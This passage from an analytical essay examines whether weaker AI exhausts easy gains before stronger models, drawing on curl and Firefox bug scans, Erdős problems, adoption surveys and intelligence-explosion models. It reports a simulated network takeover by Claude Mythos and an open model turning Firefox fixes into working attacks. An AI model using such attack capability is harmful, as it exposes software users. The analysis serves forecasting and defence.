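The model leaves out the help agents give people in working faster. In the worked example, the first agent's run gives a one-time gain worth ten months of human work. An assistant that made researchers 1.5 times as fast would add that much in 20 months and keep adding more. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Self-reports can be badly wrong, and METR (2026) considered its own newer experiment unreliable too. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents' independent work to matter more than their help to humans in the long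 run, but are unsure which matters more now.

Another assumption is that people search the whole tree at random, even when they know which branches are bare. Suppose agents have cleared the lowest 60%. Researchers who had spread their effort evenly could move it all to the remaining 40%, where each part would get two and a half times as much attention. Clearing the easy gains once would then speed up human work afterwards. Davidson's model speeds up research in a similar way, by moving people to the tasks that AI can't do.

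How well anyone can direct a search depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham's draft on innovation, describes problems where each attempt is an independent draw, like looking for new species. Intelligence helps little with these problems because nothing can replace making more attempts. In other problems, such as protein folding, past results contain hidden patterns that let a clever searcher predict the results of attempts very different from those already made. A superintelligence would have a great advantage over earlier AI only on this second kind of problem, so Yudkowsky's forecast depends on such problems being common in the fields that matter.

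Experiments also limit agents. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its agents wasted computing power, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the largest speedup the agents found. The two human contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their speedrun records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. The cost of experiments is much harder to avoid at a leading laboratory, where researchers may need a training run costing millions of dollars to learn whether a change works at full scale.

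Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do better at improving prompts, which are cheap to test, than at improving the main stage of training. This means *L* depends partly on money. When a laboratory buys more computing power, its existing agents can test some improvements that were previously too expensive to test, so they can find easy gains again even after using up the earlier ones.

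## What stronger models find where weaker ones have already worked

If earlier AI uses up the easy gains, a stronger model should find little to improve where weaker models have already searched. In spring 2026, the developers of two widely used programs, curl and Firefox, came close to testing this. Both teams had already used AI to look for vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit, before Claude Mythos Preview searched their programs. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected organisations because it considered the model dangerously good at finding such bugs. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl and 271 in Firefox.

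### curl

curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, its developers checked the code with several AI tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credits these tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

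In May, someone with access to Mythos ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg a report listing five vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, rating it low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the remaining three, which concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty bugs that were not vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms.

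Stenberg concluded that Mythos might be a little better than the earlier tools, but not enough to matter much, and that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. He thought it natural that the earlier tools had led to more fixes, because they "had many more and easier bugs to find". This is the same reasoning as in the apple-picking model.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the security industry attributed the result to the quality of curl's code. Its developers have written and rewritten the average line about four times. They have also fuzzed the program for years, feeding it large amounts of malformed input to make it fail.

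The earlier tools also started on code that people had tested for years, and they still led to hundreds of fixes, so human testing cannot explain why Mythos found fewer bugs. The drop is also smaller than it looks from the totals. The earlier tools led to between 20 and 38 fixes a month on average, so one Mythos scan found about as many bugs as they had been finding in two to five weeks.

Whichever explanation is right, curl still had many vulnerabilities left. On 12 June 2026, a month after his post, Stenberg reported in his newsletter *Daniel's week* that the developers had 18 waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week earlier. That release fixed all 18, which he described in the 26 June issue as a record for the project. The release after that fixed nine more. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced another 22, including one of high severity, a rating the project had given to only two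 others since 2021.

That makes 49 vulnerabilities in three releases, and the Mythos scan had found one of them. Some of the others may have been in code written after the scan, but the first 18 came so soon after it that new code is unlikely to account for many of them. AISLE, whose tool had searched curl before Mythos did, says it found six of those 18.

A more likely reason for Mythos's low count is that it made only one search. In early June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. That search also yielded one confirmed vulnerability. Although each of these searches found little, many people searching in different ways found a great deal. AISLE says Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research, so the rise in reports came from extra attention as well as better models.

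To check whether a model has found all the bugs it can, developers could run it twice and compare the lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two scans each find 20 bugs and have 10 in common, the estimate of how many the model can find is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. If they have only two in common, the estimate rises to 200. Both estimates are probably too low, because two scans tend to find the same easy bugs.

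In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that his team confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed the other four. The scanner found five times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the May scan, even though the developers had since fixed dozens and raised their standard for counting a flaw as a vulnerability. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses or how often it searches, so the increase could come from a better model, more searching or both.

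By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and it had published more in the first half of the year than in the previous three years combined. But Stenberg called the scanner's findings trivial, because most were problems no user had ever run into, and said he might leave the programme if this continued. In curl, the importance of a typical finding may therefore be falling faster than the number of findings. The high-severity flaw in October shows that serious ones can still turn up late.

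### Firefox

A stronger model found far more vulnerabilities in Firefox than a weaker one had found earlier. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, first worked with Anthropic to search the browser with Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that this search covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities, including 14 of high severity. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

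Mythos found twelve times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. That makes 66% high severity, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had found nearly all the easy bugs and Mythos could reach only slightly harder ones, Mythos should have found far fewer than Opus 4.6 did.

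However, Mozilla also changed how it searched. After fixing the first bugs, it built its own system around its fuzzing infrastructure, which lets it run many searches at once. In each search, a model is given a particular file, asked to find a bug there and made to write a test that triggers it, which weeds out mistaken reports. Mozilla first tried the system with Opus 4.6, which found what Mozilla calls "an impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The original 22 were therefore only some of those Opus 4.6 could find.

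Mozilla credits both the better model and the better system for the increase, but without a total for Opus 4.6 in the new system, we can't tell how much each contributed. April's fixes give a rough idea. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. About a third of those 111 were found with Mythos but fixed in other releases, another third were found with other models in the same system, and the rest were found with older methods such as fuzzing.

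Mythos found roughly 308 of the bugs fixed in April, while other models in the same system found about 37. That eight-to-one ratio would be impressive if Mozilla had used every model equally, but it may have used Mythos much more. The other models were also still finding bugs, so earlier searches had not found everything those models could find.

Several differences might explain why curl and Firefox produced such different results. A browser contains far more code than curl. Mozilla ran a large search with a system it had built for Firefox, while curl got a single scan. And curl's developers had already made hundreds of fixes with the help of AI. Firefox may be the less typical case. Erik Cabetas of Include Security said several organisations with access to Mythos had told him their results were similar to curl's.

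Human design work limited what Mythos could find in both programs. According to the curl report, safety limits throughout the code prevented the kinds of bug that are normally common in a program of curl's size. In Mozilla's logs, many attempts to break out of the browser's protections failed because engineers had earlier changed its design. Cunningham and Shetty assume in their model that human work removes easy and hard gains in equal proportion. But a design change that rules out a whole type of bug might not, and it could leave much less for an AI to find.

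Stenberg and Mozilla agree that AI tools have found more flaws of familiar kinds rather than new kinds, and Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. Much of what Mythos added therefore plausibly came from a more thorough search rather than a new kind of insight. Mozilla hopes to find every defect in Firefox eventually, which would be true exhaustion, but says it has not done so yet.

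### Open Erdős problems

Mathematics shows more clearly what a model cannot do, because an attempt either produces a valid proof or leaves the problem open. Much of the evidence comes from problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website. In September 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

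Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said by early April that AI had helped solve "fifty-odd" of the problems and that about six hundred remained. By that count, AI had helped with about 8% of the problems open when the effort began. Tao thought AI had worked through the list systematically and solved the easiest ones. He compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres high. In a mountain range, they had cleared all the lowest walls, and he expected that the next big advance in the models might get them over a few more.

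Bloom likewise thinks many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website drew attention to them, and that the solutions were simple variations on known techniques. But by August AI had also solved a few famous problems that many papers had addressed. One was the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May.

These successes do not show how often AI succeeds. As Tao pointed out in a lecture that summer, companies announce solutions but not failures, and they often don't disclose how much they spent or how much help they had from mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore ran a controlled test for Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had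 to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean.

The older models' zeros are partly due to how Bloom chose the conjectures. People had been trying AI on Erdős problems for months, and his list of open problems left out any that GPT-5.5 had already helped to solve. The test therefore measures what each model can add to what people and AI had already solved, which is close to a predecessor comparison. This selection probably had little effect on the scores, because Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before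 August. Even if one older model had solved five, adding them to the list would have given it a score of only 5 out of 73, or 7%.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements that people had then translated into Lean. The agent settled nine of them, or 2.5%. Nobody had selected those statements for difficulty, whereas Astra's 3% came from a list of the hardest problems. This suggests that Astra could solve considerably harder problems, although the two experiments used different agents and budgets.

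Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. These attempts raised the number of problems solved from two to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved each of the three additional problems in only one or two of its three or four attempts. It failed all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems.

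If each attempt had even a 5% chance of success, those 172 attempts would have produced eight or nine solutions. Most of the problems were therefore well beyond Astra at these budgets, while a few were easy enough that it solved them every time. The apple-picking model predicts this pattern for repeated runs of the same agent.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by proofs in a single OpenAI release of more than 700. Astra had not solved twelve of the 17 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI had tried Astra repeatedly on all but seven of the problems it failed to solve, so Astra had failed more than once on at least five of the twelve.

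The October results support Tao's expectation that a new advance would bring more solutions, but the number is larger than "a few more" suggests. Astra stalled after solving five of the hardest problems, yet within two months the total had more than tripled. OpenAI did not work under Epoch AI's limits on time and money, so more computing power may explain some of the difference. Even so, these solutions suggest that much can remain for the next model after one has taken the easy gains.

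In some cases, nobody may have tried the weaker model on the problem. OpenAI announced in August that Astra had made ten advances in mathematics and computer science. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a commenter who said that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the same results. These older models had an advantage, because their users knew from the announcement that a proof existed and what the answer was. But if the models could have found the proof before the announcement, Astra's apparent lead came partly from OpenAI's choice of questions.

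Solving a hard problem can also increase the number of easy gains available. Quanta Magazine describes a solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, people used related techniques to solve other important problems. Similarly, Muon created new settings for agents to adjust in the NanoGPT contest.

### AI training code

The results in mathematics concern whether a model can solve a problem, but in AI training code researchers can also measure the size of each improvement. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment he called autoresearch, in which an agent tried to improve the training code of a small language model that he had already tuned by hand. The agent tested each change by training the model for about five minutes on a single graphics processor. Over about two days, it tried around 700 changes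 and found around 20 that helped, which together reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

Karpathy said the improvements were real, he had missed them himself, and their effects added up. He did not consider them groundbreaking research. Most were small adjustments to numerical settings, and he found the agent cautious with open-ended ideas. The experiment shows that an agent can find improvements after a person has tuned the system, but not how many more a second agent would find after the first.

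AI has contributed smaller improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, where many people had already competed. Cunningham and Shetty describe two AI-written entries. One replaced slow loops with faster library functions and cut training time by about 1.2%. The other combined two operations on the graphics processor and saved about 0.9%. Muon, which people invented, had saved 21%.

This comparison makes the AI entries look worse than they were, because they came much later. Muon cut training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and by early 2026 contestants had cut it to about a minute and a half. Some of the largest human gains also came from simple changes that nobody had yet made. Contestants saved 32% with a set of known techniques, 30% by adopting an existing piece of software and 8% by upgrading another. At METR's estimate of $2,500 in human costs for each 1% saved, the better of the two AI entries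 was worth about $3,000 of human work.

A stronger reason to value Muon more is that it proved useful outside the contest. Several companies have used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and it is now part of a standard software library for AI research. Faster loops in one program are unlikely to spread as widely. Measuring each contribution by the seconds it saved leaves out this difference.

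Agents sometimes make larger gains in code that experts have already worked on. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the training software for its Gemini models by 23% in 2025. In January 2026 a system called TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of another small program by more than 15%. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones, "but executed better". The system may have improved on human work by making fuller use of approaches that experts already knew.

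The biggest speedups come from code that hardly anyone has optimised. In the AlgoTune benchmark, an agent made one program 142 times as fast, mainly by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematical library. The gain was that large more because the original program was slow than because the agent was inventive.

Anthropic's training-code task requires the same caution. The company asks successive Claude models to speed up the same AI training code, and the speedup has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. Every model starts from the same code, so the rise can't come from an easier starting point. The rise is good evidence that later models can do much more of this work than earlier ones.

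But each model starts without its predecessor's improvements. If the best model had started from code that was already 3 times as fast and reached the same final speed, it would have improved that code by a factor of about 17. That is still a large gain, but it is between models several releases apart. If the best model's immediate predecessor had reached a 40-fold speedup, the best model would have added only 30%. A forecaster who uses the 52-fold figure for each new release would count the same improvements repeatedly.

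### Separating the model from the earlier work

To test whether earlier AI uses up the easy gains, researchers would need to vary the model and the earlier AI work separately. The available cases differ in which of these changed:

| Case | Did the model change? | Did the earlier work change? | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, earlier tools and then Mythos | Yes | Yes | Months of use compared with one scan |
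| Firefox, Opus 4.6 and then Mythos | Yes | Yes | Mozilla built a new search system in between |
| Epoch AI's 68 problems, five models | Yes | No | The list left out problems that AI had already solved |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Yes | No | No model started from its predecessor's code |
| Bakouch's restarted optimizer agents | No | Yes | The new start combined human and AI improvements |
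| Autoresearch and the two AI contest entries | No | No | The comparison is with human work, often from an earlier stage |

Mythos's results can't settle the question because the model, the earlier work and the search effort all changed at once. Epoch AI's test and Anthropic's task show that newer models can do things older ones couldn't, but not how much the older models' work reduces what the newer ones can add. Bakouch's restart in the optimizer contest comes closest to changing only the earlier work. But the added work was mostly human, and Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts exhaustion only after work by other agents.

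curl's developers could run a much better test, because they keep every past version of their code. They could give Mythos the version from before the first AI scans and the version from after the resulting fixes, with the same instructions and budget for each. If it found hundreds of bugs in the older version and about twenty in the newer one, the earlier tools would have used up most of what it could find. If it found similar numbers in both, they would have used up very little. The difficulty is that curl's fixes are public, so Mythos may have learned them in training, as the models in METR's experiment seemed to have learned past speedrun improvements. Developers of private software could avoid this if they had kept their code out of the training data.

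## Whether weaker AI changes the world before stronger AI arrives

Before Mythos arrived, the developers of curl and Firefox had searched their code with weaker models. The predecessor comparison depends on this kind of use. Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling depends on even wider use, with AI spreading through much of the economy before the strongest systems exist. In 2025 and 2026, programmers adopted AI quickly, but most businesses outside software did not.

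### Use by firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms had done so between November 2025 and January 2026. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, a rise of about three percentage points in roughly five months.

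Large firms and those that work mainly with information are much more likely than others to use AI. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees and 39.7% of firms in the information sector were using AI in the spring, compared with about 14% in retail. The share among firms with fewer than 20 employees had not changed significantly since December. The 18% of firms that used AI in the winter accounted for 32% of employment, though many of their employees may not have used it themselves.

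Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share under that wording had slipped to 11%. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and within about two months the weighted share was 32%. Real adoption can't have tripled that fast. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts the unweighted share at around 9% in mid-2025, so a forecaster who compared that with the later 18% would see a surge that may be mostly due to the change of wording.

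Surveys of managers give much higher figures for use but find little effect on results. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese trade press article, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Of these firms, 69% used AI and 89% had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small businesses in a survey of a Goldman Sachs programme's alumni used AI, and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Those alumni are not typical of small businesses.

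The consultancy McKinsey found a similar gap in its survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

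A firm can therefore count as an AI user while leaving most of the easy gains untouched.

### From code to finished software

Programming is the best occupation to check for changes that weaker AI has already caused. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how their output changed.

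Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes to a project), but they worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases. The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents because Demirer and his colleagues could not isolate those agents' contribution.

Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing. With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI helped with nothing else. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages.

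Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The new apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have had more effect.

These bottlenecks partly support forecasters who expect little visible change before a large one. Weaker AI has transformed how code is written but has changed much less of what reaches users. A later system that could also review and release software might raise output far more than its improvement over the previous model would suggest, because it would remove the bottleneck. That system would still be working on code that earlier AI had helped write.

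### Crashing waves and rising tides

Slow adoption doesn't show that AI's abilities are improving slowly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, tested ability directly. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at tasks of every length.

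The researchers began with a US government catalogue of what workers do in each occupation, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote realistic examples of 6,648 tasks and gave them to 41 models. People who had done that kind of work rated the models' answers, producing more than 60,000 ratings. A score of 7 or more out of 9 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. The researchers then fitted the kind of success curve METR uses to measure time horizons.

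A wave would produce a steep curve, with models solving nearly all short tasks, failing nearly all long ones, and each new model making its gains in a narrow band in between. The curve was almost flat. The success rate across all the models was 60%, and it fell by only 6.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. With the slope Mertens and his colleagues calculated from METR's data, the same increase in length would lower success from 60% to about 34%. Newer models had improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

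The time horizon is a misleading measure of progress when success rates fall very little as tasks get longer. A small improvement at every length then greatly increases the length at which AI reaches a given success rate. In this study, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's recent measurements, while the success rate at any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. From the same data, a forecaster who looked only at the horizon would expect much more sudden automation than one who looked at success rates.

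The result is an average over thousands of tasks, so it doesn't rule out sharp thresholds for single tasks. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes how AI could go from incompetent to highly competent at one task within a model generation, but take years to become competent at all the others. The study is better evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that the decisive system will cross many thresholds at once. However, it covers only models released up to late 2025, and he could reply that none of them had the core of generality.

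The tasks were also easier than real work in some respects. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, while an employee often has to find it or get it from a colleague. The models also had to answer in no more than 700 words. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates do not show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today. He also thought gradual improvement would give people time to adapt. The Census figures suggest that many small firms are not using that time.

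### The pace of new models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.7 in April 2026, with three versions in between, or about one every twelve weeks, according to Epoch AI's list of model release dates. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by three percentage points every five months, it would reach half in about 2030. By then, Anthropic would have released about 17 more versions at the same pace.

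A straight line is a crude forecast because adoption often speeds up before it levels off. But firms' plans show no sign of a surge. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which proved nearly right. The following spring, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later.

New models reach existing users much faster. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits had stabilized under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out and the tool they already had ran on a better model.

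The same release can therefore be a small improvement for one user and a large one for another. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 4 scores 143 and Opus 4.7 scores 156. A developer who used every version saw four improvements averaging about three points. One who gave up on Opus 4 and came back for Opus 4.7 saw a single improvement of 13 points. A firm that had never used AI would compare the new model with its human staff.

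### Open models and withheld ones

Even keen adopters can use only the models available to them. The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how long a laboratory can keep an ability to itself. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. The lag is longer in computer security, where it is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

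The lag in months measures how long ago closed models passed the open model's score, not how long the open model will take to catch up. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Benchmarks may also misstate how much the models differ in practice. The newsletter Interconnects points out that standard tests run models in a simple set-up, without the software developers train them to use.

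A more serious problem is that outsiders can measure this kind of lag only for models they can score. Epoch AI's table marks Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Most outsiders also had no access to Mythos at first, or to Astra when OpenAI announced its mathematical results. If a laboratory used a model for six months before releasing it, and open models matched it four months after its release, people who relied on open models would be ten months behind, or three to four versions of Opus at Anthropic's recent pace.

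Limiting access to a model can also prepare part of the world for it. Anthropic let Mozilla use Mythos to fix security flaws in Firefox before attackers could use the model to exploit them. The restriction left most firms further behind the frontier, but many of them depend on software whose developers were closer to it.

### A network with no defenders

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how much further Mythos, a restricted model, got than other models in a simulated cyberattack. The institute, part of the British government, built a simulated company network and had each model try to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed all of them in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

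Every model faced the same network, so the test is good evidence that Mythos can carry out longer attacks than Opus 4.6. But the institute states that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the test did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. It concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them, and that its chances against well-defended ones are unknown.

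Even modest defences could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, an attacker would need a success rate of about 96% on each step to have a 30% chance of completing the attack. Defences that lowered the rate per step to 90% would cut that chance to about 3.4%. However, an attacker who could try ten times without being noticed would still have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once. The value of these defences therefore depends heavily on whether defenders detect failed attempts.

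Because the target is fixed, this comparison tests each model against an unprepared world. In a real company, the security team could have run Opus 4.6 against its own network first and closed the routes the model found. The institute plans to test models on networks with monitoring and live responses to attacks. It could also let defenders use the previous model to secure the network before the new one attacks, to learn what each new model adds to a prepared world.

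### Whose adoption matters

If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI laboratories already nearly meet the conditions that the predecessor comparison assumes, so the current model is the right baseline for forecasts of AI research. It is a poor baseline for retail, because only about one firm in seven uses AI at all. Software development lies in between, because developers widely use AI to write code, but it helps much less with getting that code released.

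A defender of the predecessor comparison can reply that adoption by the average firm hardly matters, because a laboratory trying to dominate the world would have to get past rival laboratories and the security teams of governments and large companies. These groups do seem to adopt AI early. Tinkoff and colleagues found that organisations were most often scaling up agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and curl's volunteers had tried several AI tools before Mythos was available.

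This reply is strong against the claim that one laboratory could pull far ahead of the others, since a single rival with a nearly equal system may be enough to prevent that. It is weaker as an argument about defence, because an attacker can choose the least protected target. A hospital may run old software for years after a security team elsewhere has repaired it.

Firefox shows how this can happen even when the developer is quick to use AI. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla had repaired the flaws, but users were exposed until they received the update. Every further flaw Mozilla repairs with AI gives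 attackers another fix to study.

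## Whether each generation of AI speeds up the next

The time people have to adopt an AI system before a better one arrives depends partly on whether each system helps build the next one faster. Suppose each generation improves on the last by the same amount. If every generation takes six months to build, ten take five years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, ten take about 27 months, and the total stays under 30 months however many generations follow. The second takeoff reaches the tenth generation more than twice as fast, even though its steps are the same size.

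Accelerating progress is also harder to keep up with. By the time a firm had spent a year adopting the third generation, the ninth would already be available.

### How short a generation can get

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this interval the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. He shows that progress can become explosive even if the gain in each generation doesn't grow, but the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the generations took 6 months, then 3, then 2, then 1.5, with the *n*th taking 6/*n* months, ten would take less than 18 months, which is quicker than in the 80% case. But a hundred would take 31 months, and the total would keep growing without limit, so the first ten generations would be a poor guide to what came later.

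The gains must not shrink too fast either. If each generation added only 80% as much as the last, the total gain would never exceed five times the first, however quickly the generations came.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can bring the generation time close to zero. One obstacle is that the largest training runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If no generation could take less than three months, ten generations in the 80% case would take about three years, and the generations would stop getting shorter from the fifth onwards. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far those methods can go.

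Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the loop, settle at a much faster rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit. He doesn't find this reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup then stopped growing, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Chan and colleagues make a calculation similar to the 80% example, but count doublings in AI software quality instead of generations. They assume that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the first nine take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a doubling takes about two weeks. If a training run still takes three months, developers must either make most improvements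 without a new run or fit about six doublings into each one. In the second case, each new system would be about 64 times better than the last on this scale, so even forecasters using the predecessor comparison would expect large effects.

The 76% comes from averaging estimates for three areas of AI research. For two of the three, the 90% range includes values at which progress would slow down. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of data or of computing power for experiments.

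### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one. Cunningham and colleagues express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

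In their baseline model, AI progress accelerates with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The first term, *a*, is the direct effect of better algorithms on further algorithmic progress. The product *b* × *c* is the indirect effect through AI capability. Here *b* is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithm quality, and *c* is the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to capability. Progress here means the absolute amount of improvement in a given period, such as a month.

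The total has to exceed one because an algorithm that is twice as efficient needs twice as much monthly improvement to keep the same percentage growth rate. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and researchers don't use AI. When efficiency doubles, the monthly improvement rises by only 32%, so the percentage growth rate falls by about a third. If the effect through AI capability adds 0.7, the total is 1.1. The same doubling then makes the monthly improvement 2.14 times as large, and the growth rate rises by 7%.

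In traditional industries the direct effect is well below one, because ideas become harder to find. So Good's intelligence explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research.

An acceleration inside the laboratory might not reach the economy. The condition depends only on the abilities useful for AI research, and those might improve much faster than the abilities other industries need. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and would mostly affect work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Later systems with broader abilities would enter an economy that earlier, narrower systems had changed very little.

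Revenue can create another feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips and data. This loop might sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

### A 15% threshold and a 9% estimate

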